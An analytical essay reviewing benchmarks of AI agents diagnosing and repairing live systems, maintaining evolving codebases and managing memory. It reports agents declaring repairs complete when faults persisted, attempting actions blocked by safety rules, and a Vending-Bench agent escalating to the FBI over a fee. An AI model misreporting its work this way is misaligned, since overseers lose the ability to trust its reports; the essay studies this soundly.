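An alarm usually signals a symptom. Somebody still has to find the cause, choose a repair and confirm that it worked while the system keeps running. An agent fixing a reported bug, by contrast, starts with a written description of the problem, a private copy of the code, and tests it can run as often as needed.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) write in *SREGym*, a benchmark of failures in live systems, that site reliability engineering "requires capabilities different from coding". An agent has to combine logs, measurements and configuration, use specialised tools, and carry out plans whose effects appear only when the system runs. Few other sources directly assert this premise of the separate-skill view. The coding view can accept it, though, because it is a claim about the content of the work.

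### How a live fault differs from a bug report

A failure's symptom often appears in a different part of the system from its cause. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in Train Ticket, a simulated railway booking service made up of 41 small programs. Customers report that payments are failing. The payment program depends on the order program, whose logs show a database rejecting changes because it has become read-only. To find this, an agent has to look up what the payment program depends on and then read the order program's logs.

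Several causes can also combine to produce a failure. In one SREGym problem, a hotel booking site's programs give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. Under heavy load, a brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, and the retries keep the site overloaded after the shortage ends. Agents usually spotted the trigger in the application, but none identified both interacting causes in any problem of this type.

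Investigating a live system can change it. For example, restarting a program to see whether that helps may clear the symptom and erase the evidence. Even a harmless test can mislead. *Incident-Arena* altered one task so that a hidden process restored a database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault because a test write had succeeded before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, all 17 attempts fixed the fault and reported it correctly. A person could make the same mistake, but a few more tests would probably have exposed the problem.

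### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes a related difficulty in factories and aircraft. She observes that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves the operator to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job needs unusual actions and more skill than average.

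*AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to people who supervise AI agents. It also applies when the agent is the operator, working behind a restart script. On the university group's server, the script and some routine configuration would handle the easier half of the incidents, leaving the agent with the changed interface, the damaged file and the declining answers. As the scaffold improves, the agent's success rate on the incidents it handles may fall even though the system breaks down less often.

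In the earlier estimate, preventing 20 of the 30 incidents raised the chance of handling all the rest to 65%, assuming each of the remaining ten would take a person an hour. If the prevented incidents were the easy ones and each of the remaining ten takes four hours, the same 16-hour agent has only an 18% chance of handling them all.

Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure, in Bainbridge's word, by compensating for it until it is beyond control. For example, if a program crashes every few hours and a script restarts it each time, visitors notice little, and the crashes may become much more frequent before anyone investigates.

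Her point that human operators lose skills they don't practise doesn't carry over to models, whose abilities don't fade between incidents. But she also notes that operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An agent that starts only when an alarm goes off has to get that feel from its notes and the logs.

One of her conclusions favours the coding view. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, she argues that training has to teach general strategies for solving problems with the information available. Debugging unfamiliar code is plausibly good practice for that.

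### Tests with one incident at a time

Most benchmarks of operations work are episodic tests, in which the agent starts with a single incident and stops when it submits an answer. SREGym, from May 2026, has 90 problems in live systems. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, which a language model scores against a checklist. The agent then attempts a repair, and ordinary code checks whether the fault is gone and the system has recovered. Clark and colleagues ran each agent on every problem three times, and repeated the tests with "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves.

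| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Different agents had the best diagnosis score and the best repair score. With the same model, Claude Code, a general coding agent, got both diagnosis and repair right more often than Stratus, which was built for operations. This is some evidence that self-maintenance is ordinary long-horizon coding.

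Agents often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. When Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong diagnosis, it still fixed the problem 62% of the time, and about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and at other times it saw that the failure was continuing and revised its guess.

Noise lowered the diagnosis scores of the three stronger agents by 10 or 11 points. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was already investigating.

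The agents also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure 60.8% of the time on 34 problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 28.2% of the time on 13 problems of new kinds. In one new problem, a disk intermittently failed to read data. Neither Claude Code nor Stratus proposed checking the disk in any run, and both blamed the application. The new problems may simply be harder, and 13 problems give only a rough estimate. Claude Code scored higher on them (48.7%) when noise was added, which should have made them harder.

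Cloud-OpsBench tests diagnosis alone, using recordings of 754 faults. Of the eleven models tested, GLM-5.1 did best on a small online shop, identifying both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases. GPT-5 did best on Train Ticket, with 68%. Agents choose from lists of possible components and fault types, so the benchmark doesn't test failures that nobody had listed.

GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without collecting all the evidence for it in about 30% of cases. Wang and colleagues audited 100 such cases from three models and found that in 73 of them the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 scored 88% on the easy faults, 89% on the medium ones and zero on the hard ones, in which programs slow down but can look healthy. The hard faults resemble the declining answers on the university group's server. The best model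 on them, Qwen3.5-Plus, scored 29%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

ORCA-bench, from July 2026, also uses recorded data. According to *Incident-Arena*, it has 884 incidents and 195 cases with no fault, and the weakest model tested invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. The cases with no fault matter because faults are rare in upkeep.

*Incident-Arena* (September 2026) tests the newest models on 20 tasks in live systems, with an hour for each. After the agent says it has finished, the benchmark measures the service under continued traffic, then restarts the affected program or triggers the fault again to check whether the repair lasts. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, while eight other models passed between 26% and 44%.

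Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 of the 2,967 attempts with usable records, but only 59% of those passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, often because a backlog or damaged records remained. In nearly all the others, the repair failed a safety check. Some agents had fixed a setting and then changed it to a value that broke a limit.

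Waiting longer didn't help by itself, because agents tended to keep making changes. Those that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for the rest. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts and declared 549 of those complete. Across eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

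Few of these tests include human participants. *Incident-Arena* cites one that does, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. The gap suggests some realistic operations work is still much harder for agents than for specialists, though the result comes from one kind of database.

### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kind of work continuously. An agent looks after a live online shop or booking service for about 90 minutes. During the first hour, the benchmark introduces around sixty faults at an increasing rate, including faulty code, wrong settings and network failures. The code changes have all passed the service's unit tests, as bugs that reach real users often have. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven.

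Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. The scaffold wakes it every two minutes with the alert history and its own notes, and it has up to 110 seconds to act. The alerts come from 44 fixed rules, and many have more than one active fault as a possible cause. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it.

The score gives credit for three stages in order. For each fault f in the full set F, a is 1 if the agent correctly links an alert from the fault to an incident, b is 1 if it identifies the faulty component and the exact cause, and c is 1 if it repairs the fault while it is still active. Otherwise they are 0. The score out of 100 is

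S = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/|F|) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3,

where d is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole system, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four faults. The agent completes all three stages for one, only links an alert for another, and misses the other two. It earns 1 + 1/3 out of 4, or 33.3 points, and a forbidden operation would halve that to 16.7.

An agent can therefore score up to 66.7 without repairing anything. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with both Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives each method's better result.

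| Method | Model | Alerts linked | Cause located | Repaired in time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| COCA | GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 28.0 |
| ORBIT | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 25.9 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 |
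| OpsMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 21.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |
| OpenSRE | GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.2% | 3.4% | 0% | 8.3 |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. Runbook, which uses no language model, had the highest repair rate. It looks up each alert in a fixed table and rolls the program back, restarts it or adds copies. Only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages, completing one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another.

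Ordinary code also accounts for many of the other methods' points. ORBIT links alerts to incidents with fixed rules before calling the model, and nearly all of its score comes from that step. Keep-agent and RAG use the same prompt and make one model call at each wake-up. They differ mainly in that Keep-agent groups the alerts with rules, while RAG leaves this to the model. As with waiting, fixed software did this part of the job better than the model. Keep-agent scored 41.3 to RAG's 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, and 31.3 to 8.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

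As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more reports but did little more to address the faults. ReAct went from about 4 reports at each wake-up to more than 35, while its inspections of the system rose only from about 9 to 14.

Some agents may even have made the service worse. With Kimi K2.5, RAG's runs had 50% more slow or failed requests than runs without intervention, and Codex's had 32% more. But OpsMem with GPT-5.6 Luna had 23% fewer although it repaired no faults, so much of this variation could be chance.

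### The same fault in two runs

Two runs show how an agent can find the right component and still fail. In both, the fault is a bad image tag. An image is a packaged copy of a program, and its tag identifies which version to start. With a bad tag, the system can't find a usable image, so the remedy is a rollback to the program's previous version.

In the first run, the fault hits a shop's checkout program at minute 62, while four other faults are active. Keep-agent groups the right alerts, identifies the program and the cause, and orders the rollback at minute 65. The program recovers by minute 70, two minutes before the benchmark would have removed the fault, so the repair counts.

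In the second, Claude Code also identifies the affected program, but it first makes two configuration changes that have no effect. It then tries to edit the deployment settings directly, which the benchmark's safety rules block. It orders the rollback at minute 52, and the benchmark removes the fault at minute 54, before the rollback takes effect.

Claude Code therefore knew where the problem was and had the right tool, but it chose the wrong remedies first. On a real server the fault would have stayed, and the late rollback would probably have worked. The test counts the run as a failure because of a deadline that most real faults don't have.

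### Why so few repairs succeeded

SREGym's 78.5% and SRE-Marathon's 2.4% come from different models, but Kimi K2.5 was tested in both. With Stratus, it repaired 40.4% of SREGym's problems, while the best method using it in SRE-Marathon repaired 2.3%. A weaker model could therefore explain the drop from 78.5% to about 40%, but most of the remaining drop must have other causes. The comparison is rough because the agents and the faults also differ.

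The deadline is one of those causes. A fault that lasts four to twelve minutes spans only two to six wake-ups. Most methods took about three minutes to detect a fault, and the checkout program took up to five more minutes to recover after the rollback, so the shortest faults may have ended before a correct first action could take effect.

SRE-Marathon also introduces faults far more often than normal, at about one a minute, to put agents under pressure. The university group's server had five in 90 days. Tian and colleagues also ran shorter tests of ReAct with Kimi K2.5, in which every fault stayed active until the end of the run.

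| ReAct with Kimi K2.5 | Alerts linked | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults, no removal | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 faults, no removal | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 faults, each removed after 4–12 minutes | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

With five faults and no deadline, the same agent repaired half of them, close to Kimi K2.5's result on SREGym. So the near-zero repair rate reflects the pressure more than what the model can fix. The runs also differed in their faults, intervals and machines, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the load from that of the deadline.

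Pressure doesn't explain all of the failures. With ten faults and no deadline, the agent acted on the right program but didn't repair it for 56% of the faults, the most common outcome. In the full runs, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions were on faults that were never repaired. These agents often chose the wrong remedy, as Claude Code did with the image tag.

The setup held back the coding agents in particular. Codex and Claude Code had no command line or web access and had to use the benchmark's own tools. Both ran on cheaper models than people normally choose for them. The limit of $8 per run probably mattered less, since no method spent more than $4.45 on average. A diagnosis that gave the right cause in unexpected words also scored zero.

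Small differences in the table deserve little weight. ReAct scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 on three fault schedules for the same application, and on the third it repaired 5.1% of the faults, more than any method in the main comparison. That comparison is fairer because all its methods faced the same schedules, but Keep-agent's eight-point lead over Runbook might not hold on new ones. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Keep-agent scored 31.3, slightly below Runbook.

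### What the results say about coding

An agent's score on single incidents is evidently a poor guide to how well it will handle many at once. Coding scores also come mostly from single tasks, so they are unlikely to be a better guide. But nobody has run the obvious control, which is to give an agent sixty bug reports in an hour, each with a deadline of a few minutes. Agents might do just as badly on that, in which case the gap may have more to do with the continuous workload than with operations.

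None of these benchmarks measures transfer in the strict sense, because none compares a model before and after training on code alone. They also lack the human working times needed to calculate an upkeep horizon. Their scores do offer some indirect evidence, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 lead both *Incident-Arena* and the coding benchmark ExpertCrowd-SWE, as the coding view predicts.

The two models' results agree less on individual tasks. Astra passed every attempt at one *Incident-Arena* task that Opus always failed, while Opus passed 87% of its attempts at another that Astra always failed. Across the 20 tasks, the published pass rates imply a correlation of about 0.23 between the two models, compared with 0.42 on ExpertCrowd-SWE. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

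The stage at which the runs failed is more informative. If self-maintenance is a separate skill, agents should fail mostly before any repair begins. The two coding agents in SRE-Marathon did. With Kimi K2.5, Codex missed 64% of the faults entirely and Claude Code missed 56%. Other agents more often found the fault and then failed to fix it, which fits the coding view better, since repair is the part that most resembles coding. Yet hardly any of the failures described here came from an inability to write code. The agents applied the wrong remedy, stopped before the service had recovered, or kept adjusting a system they had already fixed.

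Bug-fixing benchmarks rarely require those decisions, because they run tests on a copy of the code and end when the agent submits its answer. Developers could still train agents to make them. SRE-Marathon computes its scores from recorded evidence without a human judge, and Tian and colleagues suggest using those scores as a training signal. If agents improved quickly with that training, upkeep would look like a neglected part of software engineering, while slow progress would favour the view that it is a separate skill.

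## Keeping a system sound as changes accumulate

A repair can fix a fault and still cause problems later. Suppose that on day 52, while rewriting its query code, the university group's agent finds an old note that the literature database blocks anyone who sends more than three requests a second. The limit may have applied only to the interface that has just shut down, or it may still apply. The tests pass whether the agent keeps the limit or drops it. If the limit still applies, dropping it may get the agent blocked weeks later. Keeping an obsolete limit would leave searches slow and the code with a rule that nobody can explain.

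Drift is gradual change in the surroundings, the code or the agent's own memory that makes earlier assumptions false. Judgment under drift is the ability to decide what still holds, what to change and what to leave alone when no test gives the answer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *EvoArena* that a reliable agent has to know what changed, what remains valid and how to act under the current version. An agent on a long job writes much of its own code and memory, so it causes some of the drift itself.

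### Code that the agent has already changed

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when coding agents must keep building on their own work. The study grouped past changes to seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a set of changes that together deliver one piece of functionality. The average milestone touches 27 files. An agent receives the written specification for a milestone once it has submitted the milestones that one depends on, and its changes stay in the codebase for later milestones. For comparison, agents also attempted each milestone separately, starting from a correct copy of the project at that point in its history.

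Leading models scored above 80% on separate milestones, but the best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03% in the continuous version. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

The score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent gets to pass, and precision compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks:

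precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones that should keep passing. An agent that passes 12 of the new tests and breaks 30 old ones has a recall of 71%, a precision of 30% and a score of 42%, even though 99.5% of the old tests still pass. So most of the software can still work when the score is 38%. But a precision of 37% means roughly 1.7 broken tests for every one fixed, and few projects would accept changes like that.

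| Agent and model | Score | Precision | Recall | Milestones fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.9% | 28.0% | 40.8% | 6.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 20.9% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 13.5% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 4.8% |
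| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

The agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate throughout the sequence. Precision levelled off early for every model, because old features broke faster than the agents repaired them. In *EvoClaw*, a blog post that introduced the benchmark under its original name, Deng and Chen project that even Opus 4.6 would level off at a score of about 45%. They extended a fitted curve past the end of the data to get that figure, so it is less certain than the observed pattern.

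When Opus 4.6 broke a test, Deng and colleagues tracked that test through later milestones until the agent fixed it or the run ended. As a run went on, a growing share of the failures were either inherited from earlier milestones or tests that could no longer run. The hazard-rate estimates for thirty incidents left out this carryover of damage, but on a real server, a botched repair in the first month could make the second month's repairs harder.

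Knowing the code helped for a while. In the middle of the sequence, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they worked on the same milestones separately, presumably because they didn't have to explore the project again. Near the end, the effort rose sharply, and some agents kept editing frantically while others gave up. Within a family of models, the ones that read and searched the code most tended to score highest. The worst results came from agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running any tests.

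### What the drop means for the two views

SWE-Milestone's results are evidence against predicting long-run performance from isolated tasks. Because everything in it is coding, they leave open whether upkeep is a form of long-horizon coding. A supporter of that view can count a chain of dependent milestones as one longer coding task, as METR's rule would, but then can't cite an 80% score on separate milestones as evidence that an agent could maintain a codebase for a year.

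The original mistakes also look fairly ordinary. Deng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the causes of the failures in these chains, and it traced about 57% to a buggy attempt at the right change and the rest to a missing component or an unnecessary change that broke something. Only the last two look like poor judgment about what to change, so poor judgment accounts for at most 43% of the failures, and probably less, since an agent can also leave out a component through carelessness. It is harder to say why the agents didn't then repair the damage, but an agent that never noticed a broken feature has a problem with vigilance, whatever caused the break.

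One comparison favours the separate-skill view. GPT-5.2-Codex, the version specialised for coding, scored ten points lower than GPT-5.2. Deng and colleagues suggest that optimising a model for isolated coding tasks doesn't necessarily help with long development, which would be a failure of transfer. But this is a single pair of models, and GPT-5.2-Codex rarely ran tests, which may explain its lower score. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored higher than both.

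Scores also rose quickly between model generations. Claude Opus gained ten points between versions 4.5 and 4.6, and Claude Sonnet nearly doubled its score, from 15.2% to 29.6%. These models all date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. The comparison also lacks a human baseline. The projects' own developers completed the same changes, but presumably with colleagues reviewing their work.

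### Other tests of software that keeps changing

Newer models look better in *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), which has agents build 32 web applications from scratch through ten requests each. The code and conversation carry over between requests, and the agent never learns whether its work passed. After each later request, a second AI agent opens the application in a browser and runs five tests. Three cover the new feature, one checks that it works with an earlier feature, and one repeats a test from an earlier request.

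Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall grade, 0.694 out of 1, and Kimi K3 nearly matched it at 0.684. The grade averages over imaginary users with different levels of patience, who abandon the application once a request goes worse than they will tolerate. Across the eight models for which Nukrai and colleagues report separate grades, the grade was 0.58 on old features, 0.55 on new features, and 0.51 on tests that combined the two. All eight had their lowest grade on the combined tests.

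Old features held up best in EvoWeb, but agents kept breaking them in SWE-Milestone. This may be partly because EvoWeb repeats only one earlier test per request, while SWE-Milestone runs thousands. If an agent had broken one old feature in 200, a single randomly chosen test would miss the damage 99.5% of the time. It may also help that EvoWeb's applications are small and that the agent wrote all of the code.

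The combined tests revealed a mistake that matters for upkeep, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave each page its own copy of the data. As a result, a record that a user added on one page never appeared on pages the agent built later, even though each page worked when tested alone. Crashes and other runtime errors also became more frequent as requests accumulated. They affected 0.5% of Fable 5's requests and 36.6% of those handled by the weakest model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B.

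Code can deteriorate without failing any test. SlopCodeBench (Deng et al.) measures this by tracking whether an agent's code becomes more verbose and less well structured as the agent extends it. Such deterioration makes the next change harder before it shows up in the pass rate. SWE-CI also has agents make a series of small changes, following a project's history, but it gives them access to the correct tests as they work, so it puts less weight on deciding what to do when no test gives the answer.

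In all of these benchmarks, either the agent or the person making requests causes the change. *EvoArena* includes command-line tasks in which the environment changes instead. Xu and colleagues took 89 existing tasks and wrote up to five successive versions of each, keeping the goal the same but altering the conditions. In one example, the agent must always publish a web page on a certain port, but later versions change the deployment method, the folder, the permissions or the rules about which branch to use.

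GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the versions, and every version in 31.8% of the chains. If its successes had been independent, it would have completed only about 10% of the chains. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which suggests that the difficulty of the underlying task explains more of the failures than the changes do. Each version also comes with up-to-date instructions, so the agent has to adapt to a change that someone has already described.

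### Memory that changes with use

An agent's memory can get worse while the model stays exactly the same. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, call this ageing and divide it into four mechanisms:

- Compression: the agent condenses its notes and drops details that turn out to matter later.
- Interference: similar entries pile up and crowd out the right one.
- Revision: a fact changes, but the agent still answers with the old value.
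- Maintenance: an event such as a change of model removes facts that the memory used to hold.

The declining answers on the university group's server were a mixture of interference and revision.

Their benchmark, AgingBench, plants facts in long simulated histories, such as those of a research assistant or a software project. The main experiments have 50 sessions. At ten checkpoints, starting at session 8, the agent answers questions that a program can mark. To measure the effect of maintenance, Zhu and colleagues waited until session 30 to replace the model that runs the memory, then compared the result with an identical run that kept the original model. They tested six models and ten memory systems, four of which are shown in the table, with losses in percentage points.

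| Memory system | Model | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 37 | 57 | 0 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Notes the agent manages itself | GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 17 | 50 | −21 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Repeated consolidation | GPT-4o-mini | 88 | 16 | 19 | 7 |
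| | GPT-6 Luna | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| SimpleMem, which extracts and searches short entries | GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Stronger models lost far fewer facts when they managed their own notes. GPT-4o-mini lost 76% of the facts, GPT-6 Luna lost 9%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 1%. Upgrading the model barely helped search over raw history, because a fixed index chooses which passages the model sees. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model fixes only the stages of the memory process that it performs. Notes with a tight word limit deteriorated with every model they tested.

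This mostly supports the coding view. In two of the combinations, every kind of loss was small over 50 sessions, and an agent could presumably replace a poor memory system with one of them, which is an ordinary programming job. The self-managed notes also held up in 200-session histories in which facts changed more often.

The questions were easier than real work, though, because each one named the fact needed. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked the agent to do something that depended on the fact, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell across the memory systems they tried. Even with the whole history in view, agents did badly when they had to work out how many times a value had changed or what it had been before. Someone tracing a fault often needs this kind of information, such as which settings changed in the week before the fault appeared.

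Changing the model can also damage a memory that the previous model maintained well. With repeated consolidation, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 at session 30 caused the loss of another 64 percentage points of stored facts. The replacement was apparently the newer Haiku 5.5, which discards far more when it consolidates. An agent that runs for months may well go through such a change, and the upgrade could look like an improvement until someone asks about an old fact.

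### When the repairer has deteriorated too

An agent that repairs itself has to diagnose the problem with its own notes, tools and code, any of which may be faulty, whereas an administrator repairs a server from outside it. Suppose the university group's agent is giving worse answers because its scaffold picks out the notes that share the most words with a question, even when their conclusions are outdated. When the agent searches its notes for the cause, the scaffold selects them the same way, and the agent reads the same outdated conclusions as before. If the notes contain a wrong diagnosis from an earlier attempt, it looks the same as a correct one.

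The agent may also have no sign that anything is wrong. As competing entries accumulated in AgingBench's search-based memory, GPT-4o-mini rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. When a task depended on the memory, most failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing fact.

Zhu and colleagues have a method for locating this kind of fault. They ask the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its memory normally. In the second, it receives the right entries from its own store. In the third, it receives the relevant parts of the original conversation. Writing the accuracies as A₁, A₂ and A₃,

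retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

storage error = A₃ − A₂

reasoning error = 1 − A₃.

For example, accuracies of 50%, 70% and 95% would mean that retrieval accounts for 20 points of the lost accuracy, storage for 25 and reasoning for 5. The remedy would be to fix the notes and the search, and a better model would help little unless it also took over the note-taking and searching. But the method needs the original history and a set of correct answers, so an agent that has kept only condensed notes can't use it on itself.

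The difficulty is smaller than it would be for a person whose judgment had slipped, because the model doesn't wear out. A strong model given the full history answered nearly all of AgingBench's direct questions. So the agent's ability to reason was usually intact, but the information it was working from had deteriorated. A scaffold could give a second copy of the model the raw logs without the agent's notes. The copy would have neither the agent's experience of the system nor its accumulated mistakes, but it would still share any blind spots that come from the model itself.

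### A separate maintainer

*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) takes this approach further by handing maintenance to a separate program. VIGIL reads another agent's event log, usually for the past day, and uses fixed rules to label each event with an emotion, such as anxiety for a delay or relief for a success. The labels fade with a default half-life of 12 hours, and repeated negative ones indicate a problem. VIGIL then proposes changes to the agent's instructions and code. It cannot alter a protected part of the instructions, and it does not apply the code changes.

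Cruz tested VIGIL on a reminder agent built for the purpose, with a log of 12 events. The agent told users that reminders were set without waiting for the server to confirm them, and the average delay was 97 seconds. After the changes VIGIL proposed, premature messages fell from 12 out of 12 to none, and the delay fell to 8 seconds. It isn't clear why waiting for confirmation would make the server faster. Part of the improvement may come from how the delay was measured, since the original log mixed two kinds of timestamp, which made delays hard to calculate.

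The test provides little evidence about how VIGIL handles unforeseen faults, because its built-in list of remedies already included the two this agent needed, waiting for confirmation and standardising timestamps. A person also has to start each round of maintenance.

VIGIL's diagnostic tool crashed during the test because one part of the code called another with conflicting arguments. VIGIL reported the exact error, suggested two corrections and continued with a rougher diagnosis. Cruz calls this self-repair without external intervention, but the paper also states that somebody corrected the error manually before running VIGIL again. The episode is a fair example of self-diagnosis. It also shows that a program that maintains other software can fail too, so it needs its own monitor.

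### Returning to a saved state

The other remedy is to go back to a version from before the problems began. In SWE-Milestone, the same models scored above 80% when each milestone started from a correct copy of the project, which gives some idea of how much a sound starting point helps. An agent would gain less from a reset, because those copies came from the projects' human developers and included all the earlier milestones, whereas an agent working alone can only go back to its own older work.

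For code, finding the first bad version can be simple. If the agent saves a version every night and has a test that reveals the fault, it can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeat. With 90 nightly versions, this takes at most seven tests. Programmers do this routinely, and a coding agent could too.

Old versions of a memory are useful as well. Xu and colleagues built EvoMem, which records the old content, the reason for the change and the evidence behind it whenever an agent overwrites something in its memory. The agent can consult these records when a question depends on an earlier state. Across *EvoArena*, EvoMem raised average accuracy by only 1.5% and accuracy on whole chains by 3.7%. The gain was much larger for GPT-5.5 on the command-line tasks, where the share of chains it completed rose from 31.8% to 45.5%. These results support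 keeping a history that the agent can consult, but the experiments didn't test whether restoring an old state would fix an agent that had deteriorated.

A reset works best when the damage can be dated and the surrounding systems haven't changed since. On the university group's server, all the remaining backups were made after the file was damaged, and it was unclear when the answers began to get worse. Even a backup from before day 19 would restore an expired certificate and query code for an interface that no longer exists. The agent would then have to decide which later changes to reapply.

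## Agents left running for weeks

Most benchmarks test the parts of self-maintenance separately and within a few hours. Longer runs combine them and also show when people had to step in. But there are only a few such runs, and hardly any were set up to study self-maintenance.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. An agent had to order stock by email, set prices, and tell a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to refill the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or 5 to 10 hours of real time, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. The agent's context included only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes in a database.

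Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Yet every model had runs that broke down, usually after the same small mistake. The agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of their expected delivery date, although they could come later that day. When the refill failed, it looked for a larger problem instead of waiting. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. In its worst run, o3-mini typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them took effect.

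Nobody repaired these runs. When an agent went idle, the scaffold prompted it to continue, which kept the run going but didn't fix what had gone wrong, much like the restart script on day 66. A few agents recovered on their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, gave up, then noticed more than 800 messages later that the delivery email was dated after its failed refill.

A short script that checked the storeroom before each refill would have prevented the most common mistake. But to write it, the agent would have had to realise that an expected delivery might not have arrived, and realising this would have been enough to avoid the mistake without any code.

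Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the growing history caused the breakdowns. For each model, they compared the average day it stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token window filled up.

| Model | Window full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
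| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between when a model's context window filled and when it broke down was 0.167, which they took as evidence that growing input can't be the whole explanation. That low figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't show that a full window causes breakdowns, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will tend to both fill its window and break down later.

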